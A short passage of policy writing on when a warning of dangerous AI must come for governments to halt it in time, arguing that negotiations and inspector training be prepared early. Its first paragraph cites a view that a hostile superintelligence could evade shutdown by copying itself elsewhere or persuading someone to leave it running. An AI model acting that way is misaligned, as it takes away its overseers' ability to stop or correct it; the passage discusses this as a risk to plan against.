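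The response may also stop working if the alarm comes too late. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to think people could simply switch off a hostile superintelligence, because it could copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone to leave it running. They think people could only stop it beforehand. If so, the best evidence would arrive too late to use, so people would have to act on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms.

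How early the alarm must sound depends on how long the response takes. If governments need two years to negotiate a halt and train inspectors, a reliable warning one year ahead comes too late, and a warning three years ahead will often be wrong. They could shorten the delay by agreeing the terms and training the inspectors now. If the danger never comes, they will have wasted some diplomats' time, so weak evidence is enough to justify these preparations. The halt could then wait for stronger evidence.
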